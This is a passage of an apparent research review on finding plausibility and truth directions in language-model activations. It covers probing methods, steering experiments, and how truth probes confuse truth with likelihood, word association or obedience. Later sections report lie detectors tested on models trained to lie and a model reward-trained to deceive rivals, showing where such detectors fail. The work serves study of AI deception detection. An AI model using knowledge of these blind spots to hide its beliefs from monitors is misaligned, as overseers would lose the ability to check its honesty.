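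This test is stricter than choosing between two sentences because it requires a separate prediction for each sentence, as an error detector would. The vectors provide three numbers per sentence and likelihood provides only one, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The principal components and random directions also provided three numbers and did worse than the vectors, and removing any one vector made no significant difference to the yes-or-no judgments in the table.

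### What the vectors may be measuring

To interpret the vectors, Lepori and colleagues compared projections onto them with human ratings of various properties. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought the events were, and less with the other properties. Correlations for the improbable–impossible vector were spread across several properties, including how easy a sentence was to imagine, whether it made sense and how grammatical it was. Projections onto the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mostly with how easily people could picture the sentence and whether it made them think of physical objects or places.

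The researchers suggest that people may use imagination to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. A simpler explanation is that a vector built from the inconceivable source sentences may partly measure whether the last noun is concrete, because those sentences put an abstract noun, such as "sigh" or "yesterday", where the verb needs something concrete.

One could check this with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses them as a baseline for claims about what language models represent. It averages the static vectors of the words in each sentence and reruns tests that other researchers had used as evidence of a "pain" direction in 25 language models. If such an average could separate the freezer sentence from the sigh sentence, word meanings alone would be enough to explain that result. The average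 could not separate Kauf's swapped sentences, because both contain the same words. Since the larger models succeed on those swaps, at least the probable–inconceivable vector must reflect who does what to whom.

### Steering a model towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues give preliminary evidence that models use these directions. They added the difference vectors, multiplied by 5, to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while each model completed 30 sentences. Without an added vector, Gemma's continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, they included "new song" and "video game", and with the vector for inconceivable events, they included "smile".

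Steering failed in other cases. Llama still wrote that the ball was hit with a "bat" when steered towards the inconceivable, and some of Gemma's output was broken markup. The researchers measured success by the surprisal of the new words under the unsteered model, which was lowest for improbable steering, higher for impossible and highest for inconceivable. But surprisal measures how unlikely text is, so it can't show whether steering changed plausibility or just made the text stranger. The researchers compared steering only with no steering. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much strangeness any large disturbance produces, and people could rate whether the resulting events were possible.

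### How well plausibility carries over to other sentences

In a 2023 study, Kauf and colleagues trained linear probes to label single sentences as plausible or implausible. Their results show that a direction learned from one kind of sentence may not work on another. They trained a separate probe for each layer of five models and put the plausible and implausible versions of each sentence in the same split, either training or test. To estimate a ceiling on the probes' performance, they trained the same kind of classifier on average human ratings of the sentences.

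Probes on the late layers about matched the ceiling of 98 percent accuracy on swaps of a person and a thing, like the teacher and the laptop. They reached roughly 72 to 79 percent on swaps of two people or animals, like the nanny and the boy, where the ceiling was 84 percent. When the researchers trained probes on person-thing swaps and tested them on swaps of two people or animals, accuracy fell to between 56 and 65 percent.

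Part of that fall is unrelated to the models, since a classifier using human ratings also dropped, to 73 percent. A boy tutoring a nanny is less implausible than a laptop buying a teacher, so a threshold set for sentences like the second is wrong for sentences like the first. The models' probes lost more accuracy than this explains. Kauf and colleagues conclude that breaking a rule about what a verb requires leaves a distinct trace in the vectors. When probes were trained on the nanny sentences and tested on the laptop sentences, late-layer accuracy was about 67 to 83 percent.

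Changing the grammar caused similar trouble. Probes trained on active sentences and tested on passive ones scored below chance in the early layers, probably because they had learned to treat sentences beginning with "The laptop" as implausible, which is wrong for "The laptop was bought by the teacher". In late layers they scored between 53 and 79 percent, depending on the model. Probes trained on both forms did about as well as probes trained and tested on one, so the vectors contain a signal that works for both, but training on a single form may not find it.

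Lepori's vectors seem to transfer better, probably in part because of the scoring. Comparing two projections avoids the errors that a misplaced threshold can cause when labelling a single sentence. The models also differ, since four of Kauf's five date from 2021 or earlier. The single-sentence results are more relevant to an alarm, and they suggest training it on many kinds of event and many sentence forms.

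### Impossible is not the same as false

Statements that describe impossible events are false, so a plausibility direction might actually be a truth direction. Lee (2026) studied a stronger kind of impossibility in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Lee wrote 85 prompts from 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sentence "This sentence is false". The prompts included a coherent control for each case.

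The model sorted 55 percent of the statements into the correct one of four categories and labeled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes. A linear probe on its vectors separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 79 percent, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so the larger class doesn't dominate. Classifiers that used only length or word and letter patterns scored between 49 and 54 percent. The probe was tested on cases absent from its training data, but every coherent statement was also a control, so it may have learned to recognize the way Lee wrote controls.

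Lee points out that a false statement can be internally coherent, such as the claim that Jane Austen married a clergyman, and that a detector trained only on impossible events could miss it. Lee did not compare true statements with false ones, so the study does not show whether falsehood and impossibility lie along different directions. Lee also studied only one small model and did not test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

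### A control from research on grammar

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* builds its probes much like modal difference vectors, by subtracting the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones. One condition reverses the usual relation between grammaticality and likelihood in the training data, taking the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of those available and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth.

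Across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with probes fitted without regard to likelihood, and in some models it rose by up to 6 points. Even the successful probes were not very accurate to begin with, averaging about 67 percent on English sentences in five of the best models, but they evidently detected something other than likelihood.

Probes for grammaticality mostly did not pick up plausibility. Probes fitted to one grammatical contrast worked on another in 56 percent of cases, but on contrasts such as plausibility, truth or ease of imagining in only 11 percent. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, using probes trained on ordinary sentences and copies spoiled by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Their probes were better than likelihood at detecting ungrammatical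 sentences but worse on the plausibility pairs that Kauf and colleagues had used.

Wang and colleagues also found that a linear model could predict 51 to 68 percent of the variation in sentences' average log-probability from the vector at each sentence's last token. Lepori's vectors come from the same position, and in their source sentences the more plausible ending is usually also the more probable one. Lepori's vectors therefore probably reflect likelihood to some extent.

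Researchers could test how much the improbable–impossible vector depends on likelihood by building it entirely from pairs in which the impossible sentence is the more likely one, then testing it on ordinary pairs. For example, baking a cake inside a kiln is odd but possible, while baking one inside a freezer is impossible, yet "freezer" may well be the more probable word in a sentence about cake. A vector that measured only likelihood would score well below 50 percent on the ordinary pairs, while one that measured only plausibility would do about as well as the original.

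A mixture could also be taken apart. If plausibility contributes $p$ to the difference vector and likelihood contributes $l$, then

$$\bar{v}_{\text{ordinary}} \approx p + l, \qquad \bar{v}_{\text{reversed}} \approx p - l$$

and averaging the two leaves $p$, provided that the likelihood gaps are about equally large in both sets. Using both sets would also help with a problem that reversed pairs have by themselves. Their impossible sentences tend to be on topic and their possible ones off topic, so a vector built only from them might learn that anything off topic is possible.

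## How a truth direction is found

Researchers began looking for directions that separate true statements from false ones around 2022, using methods much like those Lepori and colleagues later used for plausibility. The methods differ in whether they need labelled statements and in which direction they choose when several would separate the statements. The best of these directions work on topics absent from the data used to find them, and adding them to a model's vectors changes whether the model treats a statement as true. Showing that such a direction represents a belief is harder than showing that it has these properties.

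### A classifier trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They built most of them from tables and made the false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen's atomic number as 34 instead of 1. Their probe, a small neural network, took the vector at a statement's final token in one layer and predicted whether the statement was true.

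Each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which facts about cities are true. The middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model, gave the best average accuracy, 83 percent, while the last layer gave 71 percent. Accuracy at the middle layer ranged from 69 percent on chemical elements to 92 percent on cities. The best layer of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, gave 71 percent. Asking OPT directly whether the statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave 54 percent.

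The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written itself. About half were true, but it labelled roughly 70 percent of them true, and its best accuracy was 64 percent with a threshold of 0.5 for "true". Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71 percent. The classifier's ranking of statements therefore carried over to the new sentences better than its threshold did. The plausibility probes of Kauf and colleagues had the same problem. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses the method, avoids it by scoring all four answers to a multiple-choice question and picking the one with the highest score.

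Azaria and Mitchell's network had three hidden layers, so it could separate true statements from false ones with a curved boundary. Their results show that the vectors contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along a single direction.

### Finding a direction without labels

A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues had published contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to avoid labels because people can't reliably label answers to questions that are too hard for them. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

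The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They save the model's vector for each version. The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that they come from different words, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then turns the two adjusted vectors into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize this loss over $n$ questions:

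$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

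The loss contains no labels, so the probe sorts the answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each group treated as the true one and kept the higher score, so its accuracy could not fall below 50 percent. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

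On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same vectors reached 83.7 percent, so the vectors contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised method missed. A probe trained on one task usually also worked on others, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative".

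The method's weakness is that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, cite a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that for any such probe, an arbitrary other probe can have the same loss. For example, a classifier could track any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, although it had nothing to do with truth. A linear probe can do this only if the model's vectors represent the property in a suitable way. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference between the two versions after the difference in wording.

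That assumption failed when *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tried the method on LLaMA-30B with plain factual sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. In the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". These probes had a hidden layer, which made it easier for them to recover the difference in wording that subtracting the averages should have removed.

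### Logistic regression and the difference of means

With labels, the usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. It chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\Bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's output. A true statement that scores 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.303.

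Marks and Tegmark explain why this procedure can miss the direction in which the model represents truth. When statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature. The good detectors that Sadeghi and Becker describe are tilted in the same way.

Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, is much simpler. As in the plausibility vectors of Lepori and colleagues, the direction is a difference of averages, with $\mu^+$ for the true statements and $\mu^-$ for the false ones:

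$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $x$ is a statement's vector after subtracting the average of the whole dataset. Schouten and colleagues note that Li and colleagues used this difference to steer models towards true answers before Marks and Tegmark turned it into a probe.

Four invented statements in two dimensions show how the methods differ. Suppose that the other feature is whether a statement is about Europe:

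| Statement | Vector |
|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (3, 1) |
| True, about somewhere else | (1, −1) |
| False, about Europe | (−1, 1) |
| False, about somewhere else | (−3, −1) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (4, 0). If a new statement has the vector (1, 0.5), its score is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 4. Since $\sigma(4)$ is 0.98, the probe classifies it as true.

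With enough training, logistic regression instead converges to the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. Both true statements score 2 and both false ones score −2, so being about Europe no longer affects a statement's score. This makes the probe a cleaner detector, but its direction is 45 degrees away from the change that turns a false statement into a true one.

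The difference matters when researchers use a direction to change a model's vectors. Adding (4, 0), the average difference between true and false statements, to either false statement produces exactly the vector of the true statement about the same place. A shift of (2, −2) along the logistic regression probe's direction raises the probe's score by the same amount as (4, 0) does. But adding (2, −2) to the false statement about somewhere else changes the other feature along with truth and gives (−1, −3), which is unlike either true statement.

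Mass-mean probes can also include a correction for the other feature when the new statements come from the same source as the training data:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary within the true and false groups. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed data with the same spread in both groups, the corrected direction matches that of logistic regression. They therefore use the correction only for classification and keep the uncorrected $\theta$ as their candidate truth direction.

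### Locating the vectors that affect the verdict

Before fitting any probes, Marks and Tegmark used patching, their transplants between the Toronto and Chicago statements, to decide which vectors to study. The prompt contained two statements about other cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They replaced vectors in the Chicago run with those from the same position and layer of the Toronto run, and the later layers continued from the replacements.

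In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing vectors strongly affected the verdict in three regions. The first was the name of the city, where the vectors probably represent Chicago or Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt, where the vectors already contain the verdict and directly produce words such as "true". The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

Those tokens are the same in both runs, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the vectors at these tokens store whether the statement is true. For the 13B model, they used the layer 15 vector at the full stop because vectors at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, all statements ending in "China" might be grouped together, true or false.

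Patching shows that these vectors affect the verdict, but it does not show what they represent. They might record how closely Toronto is associated with Canada, which would be just as useful for judging this statement. Their location also varies, since the larger 70B model summarized statements about cities at the full stop, but not statements about Spanish words.

### How well the probes transfer between topics

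If a probe detects truth in general, it should work on topics that have little in common with its training data. Marks and Tegmark tested this with simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand. One set consists of statements about which country a city is in, another gives the English meanings of Spanish words, and others compare numbers between 51 and 99. Marks and Tegmark also used more varied statements collected by other researchers.

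Transfer was generally good in the 13B and 70B models. Probes trained only on comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish words, whether they were logistic regression, contrast-consistent search or mass-mean probes. The two sets differ in topic and sentence structure, so a probe that had learned only facts about numbers should have failed. Transfer was worse in the 7B model, especially for mass-mean probes.

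Training on statements together with their opposites helped, and Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that it weakens some confounders. When two names are closely associated, statements of the form "The city of Beijing is in China" tend to be true and those with "is not in" tend to be false, so a probe trained on both kinds can't rely on association. A further control, a probe trained on likely and unlikely text, transferred poorly overall.

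### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They prompted the models to label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. At the last word and full stop of each statement, they added a probe's direction to the model's vectors if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average vector for false statements gave the same probe score as the average vector for true statements.

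They measured the model's verdict by $PD$, the average difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". If $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are its values for true and false statements without any change, and $PD^-_*$ is its value for false statements after adding the direction, the normalized indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Swapping the plus and minus signs gives the formula for making the model label true statements FALSE. A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if false statements started at −0.5 and true ones at 0.5, an intervention that raised the false ones to 0.35 would have an effect of 0.85.

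The table shows the effects in LLaMA-2-13B. None of the probes had seen any statements about Spanish words during training.

| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
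| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations almost reversed the model's true-or-false answers on an unrelated topic. The other methods had much weaker effects, although their probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This difference fits the two-feature example. The gap between methods was smaller in the 70B model, where the mass-mean direction from these statements scored 0.81 and 0.95, and logistic regression scored 0.61 and 1.00.

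Some results are harder to explain. In the 13B model, a mass-mean direction from "larger than" comparisons alone scored 0.71 and 0.79, well above the direction from both kinds of comparison, even though training on both kinds had made the probes more accurate. The direction from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a large effect on verdicts does not by itself show that a direction represents truth.

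### What else the direction could represent

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe can pass tests like these by detecting a confounder, such as whether a statement is commonly believed or easy to verify. More varied training statements could rule out some confounders but not all, because researchers can't reliably label statements such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their own statements to separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

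Doing without labels does not solve the problem. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr\bigl(x \wedge P(x)\bigr) + \Pr\bigl(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)\bigr) = 1$$

If $P$ means "commonly believed", a probe could give each statement the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and give its negation the remaining probability. The two probabilities would always add up to 1, as contrast-consistent search requires.

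Levinstein and Herrmann's list also includes the property of being believed by a particular person, and more recent experiments suggest that this is a practical concern. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

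In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, using the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Detectors based on internal vectors had been more accurate on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

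A probe's output may also fail to measure how strongly a model believes something. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster who predicts stock prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle doesn't believe those predictions or trade on them. Contrast-consistent search also trains the probe to give extreme answers even if the model itself is uncertain. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, although both pairs add up to 1.

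Levinstein and Herrmann suggest using statements about chance to test for degrees of belief. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the correct probability for "The ball drawn is purple" is 0.4. Researchers could train and test probes on such probabilities without labeling every statement true or false.

### When a truth direction would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann draw on three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for representations in language models. A pattern in the vectors must carry information about a property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein adapt these ideas into four requirements for belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

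- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when a statement is merely reworded.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, in deciding what to write.

Marks and Tegmark's directions do well on accuracy, at least for simple statements in the larger models. Directions found using statements about numbers also work on statements about Spanish words, which is good evidence of uniformity. However, the truth direction sometimes differs between affirmative and negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity.

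The evidence on coherence is mixed. Schouten and colleagues tested how a probe's score for a statement changes when another statement precedes it. For example, the statement that a picture shows four children playing in water should raise the score for the statement that the children are wet. Relevant information usually moved the scores in the right direction, but irrelevant information, which should make no difference, also moved them. In LLaMA-2-7B, for probes trained on statements without any context, an unrelated sentence changed the score about 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as the relevant one. Including relevant context in the training data reduced this to about 0.6 to 0.8 times, which is still a large effect.

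Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide the best evidence that models use a truth direction, but their prompts ask the model to judge whether a statement is true. Schouten and colleagues looked for a wider role in LLaMA-2-13B. They shifted the vectors of a premise towards falsehood and measured the effect on a conclusion that follows from it. The conclusion's score fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of statements that the premise contradicts rose. The direction seems to play some part in inference, but they measured the conclusion along that same direction, so the experiment does not show an effect on what the model writes.

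Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of a more demanding test. The prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers would shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether it then recommends the newspaper. This would test whether the model relies on the direction when giving advice, without asking it to label anything true or false.

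## Tests that set truth against likelihood

A truth direction might only measure how likely a statement is as text, because true statements are usually more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark, and later von Klinski and colleagues, tested this with false statements that are more likely than the true ones. The best truth probes still rank the true statements higher, so they don't just measure likelihood. Haller and colleagues made both true and false statements less familiar, for instance by adding typos, and found that the two become harder to tell apart. Many published probes also track other properties that usually go with truth, such as whether an answer follows its instructions.

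### Negated statements and a probe for likely text

Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of the statements in their study correlates with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns them. The table shows the correlations.

| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

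A probe that detects likely text would therefore separate true from false well for the affirmative statements but badly for their negations, because the country that best fits the city makes a negated sentence false.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes trained to detect likely text could also separate true statements from false ones. They used LLaMA-13B, an earlier Meta model, to generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens in the style of web text, not factual statements. Each passage ended with either the token the model rated most likely or the one it ranked 100th. One passage with an unlikely ending is a programming question that breaks off at "I have installed python 3.7 together". Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending were accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements. They did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where the likely statements tend to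 be false.

The probes' below-chance score suggests that they picked up likelihood in the factual statements and that this led to wrong answers. If they had learned something with no bearing on those statements, they would have scored about 50 percent. Probes trained on cities and their negations can't rely on likelihood or association, and they did better on the negated Spanish statements than probes trained on affirmative sentences alone.

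Transfer from number comparisons to affirmative Spanish statements succeeded, but this is weak evidence because likelihood alone would also give high accuracy on those statements. Accuracy on the negated statements is the better test.

### A likely-text direction that changes verdicts

The likely-text direction classified statements poorly but was effective at changing the model's verdicts. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions on the Spanish statements, the difference of means between likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, where 1 means a full reversal of the verdict. In the 70B model, its effects were 0.68 for turning false statements into TRUE and 0.27 for turning true ones into FALSE. The direction that logistic regression found in the same passages had almost no effect in the 13B model (0.05 and 0.08).

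Marks and Tegmark point out that this experiment used only affirmative sentences about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, but they still list the size of the effect as an open question. The likely-text direction may combine part of the truth direction with much that is unrelated to truth. The unrelated part would vary from statement to statement and make the probe rank them poorly, while the model's verdict might depend only on the part related to truth.

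Repeating the experiment on negated statements would help show whether the direction represents how well a word fits its context or overlaps with truth. If it represents fit, adding it to "The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'neighbor'" should push the verdict towards FALSE, because a better fit between the two words counts against the negated statement. If it overlaps with truth, the same addition should push the verdict towards TRUE.

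### Association between names

Marks and Tegmark also suggest that models represent something between likelihood and truth, which they call "close association". Closely associated terms, such as Beijing and China, tend to appear together in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones.

They base this on how the vectors of the 13B model change from layer to layer. In early layers, the direction from false to true is opposite for affirmative and negated statements about cities. In later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and eventually line up.

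A simple model shows how association could produce this pattern. If truth contributes a vector $t$ to the difference between true and false statements, and association contributes a vector $a$, then

$$d_{\text{affirmative}} = t + a, \qquad d_{\text{negated}} = t - a$$

When $t$ and $a$ are at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between the two differences is

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2}$$

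The cosine is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when association and truth are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. If $a$ is twice as long as $t$, the cosine is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6. So the model may compute early whether the city and the country belong together, and only later combine this with the word "not".

Model size also seems to matter. The 13B model separates true from false along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while the 70B model uses the same direction for both. All this is still a hypothesis, since Marks and Tegmark did not isolate an association feature or intervene on it.

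Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* why association is a problem for error detection. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". "Chicago" is wrong, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago. To find such errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

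In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were labelled "associated", meaning that they depended on the subject at least as much as correct answers do. Existing detection methods separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. However, some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the labels themselves, since they select errors that depend heavily on the subject.

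Most of Marks and Tegmark's false affirmative statements are an easier test because they lack a strong association. They were made by replacing the right country with a random one, which gives sentences like "The city of Baghdad is in China". The negated statements do separate truth from association, but false affirmative sentences with a strong association, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", would be a harder test.

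### Making the false answer the likelier one

Negation changes the sentence as well as the likelihoods. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the question and its two answers the same and used the context to reverse the likelihoods. Their prompt contains 16 rounds of simple questions, such as whether 7 is a prime number. Each round gives the correct answer, followed by a reply that is usually wrong, and a scoring rule awards one point for a wrong reply and none for a right one. In the 17th round, the researchers insert either the right or the wrong answer and read the model's vectors. The wrong answer was more likely in all 100 pairs, with an average log-likelihood of −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the right answer.

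They ran this test and two others on eight published probes, one of them in two versions. In the compliance test, a prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the format, while the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it. In the persona test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt lets the model agree or disagree with her.

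The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means that the probe follows the competing property.

| Training data of the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
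| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, main direction of difference | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
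| Von Klinski's new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Three of the published probes clearly pass the likelihood test. Two were trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, including the negated statements, so likelihood did not reliably indicate truth in their training data. The third is Cooney's, which reads the model's vectors while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. None of the other probes scores close to 0, so none detects only likelihood, but several are not much better than chance.

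These results vary between models. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.956 on Gemma 3 27B but 0.592 on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026. The chat version of that probe scored 0.836 on Gemma 3 and 0.999 on Gemma 4, and Cooney's probe scored 1.000 on both.

The likelihood test is weak because the prompt gives the correct answer to every question, including the last one. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that answer, even if the model could not identify prime numbers. Leaving out the correct answers would show whether the probes can draw on what the model learned in training.

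### Probes that follow obedience

The compliance results are much worse. All three probes that passed the likelihood test scored below 0.15, so they almost always ranked a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a right answer in other brackets. The answer in the requested brackets may also be the likelier string, but that probably doesn't explain why these probes failed, because they had handled reversed likelihoods in the likelihood test. Only one published probe did well on compliance, and it was completely inverted on the persona test.

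*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to models playing historical characters. It also notes that such probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. However, the direction for what people of an era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, which the paper presents as evidence that the probes don't track only coherence or likelihood.

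Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why failures like those on the compliance test are so easy to produce. If two labels agree on every training example, the training data can't determine which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any probe trained only on allies,

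$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered rivals falsely every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 at detecting truth in conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 at detecting the answer the model had been trained to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at detecting truth from the same vectors. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from including conversations where the true answer and the trained answer differ.

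A truth probe that scores near zero therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost or hidden the truth. Jayabahu also cautions that the successful probe may only be reading a copy of the bit in the prompt, and that the experiment doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

### Training data in which the usual cues disagree

Von Klinski and colleagues applied a similar remedy to factual statements. A third of their probe's training data is affirmative statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and another third is negated ones. The rest is yes-or-no questions paired with an instruction that calls for the wrong answer, such as asking whether oxygen has the symbol O after telling the model to always answer "No". They train the probe on both answers, labelling "Yes" true and "No" false in this example, even though the model assigns the false answer more than 99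 percent of the two answers' combined probability.

A probe trained only on these questions could learn to detect disobedience instead of truth, because answering them truthfully always means disobeying the instructions. Including the plain statements in the training data prevents this, since in them the model has only been asked to state a fact.

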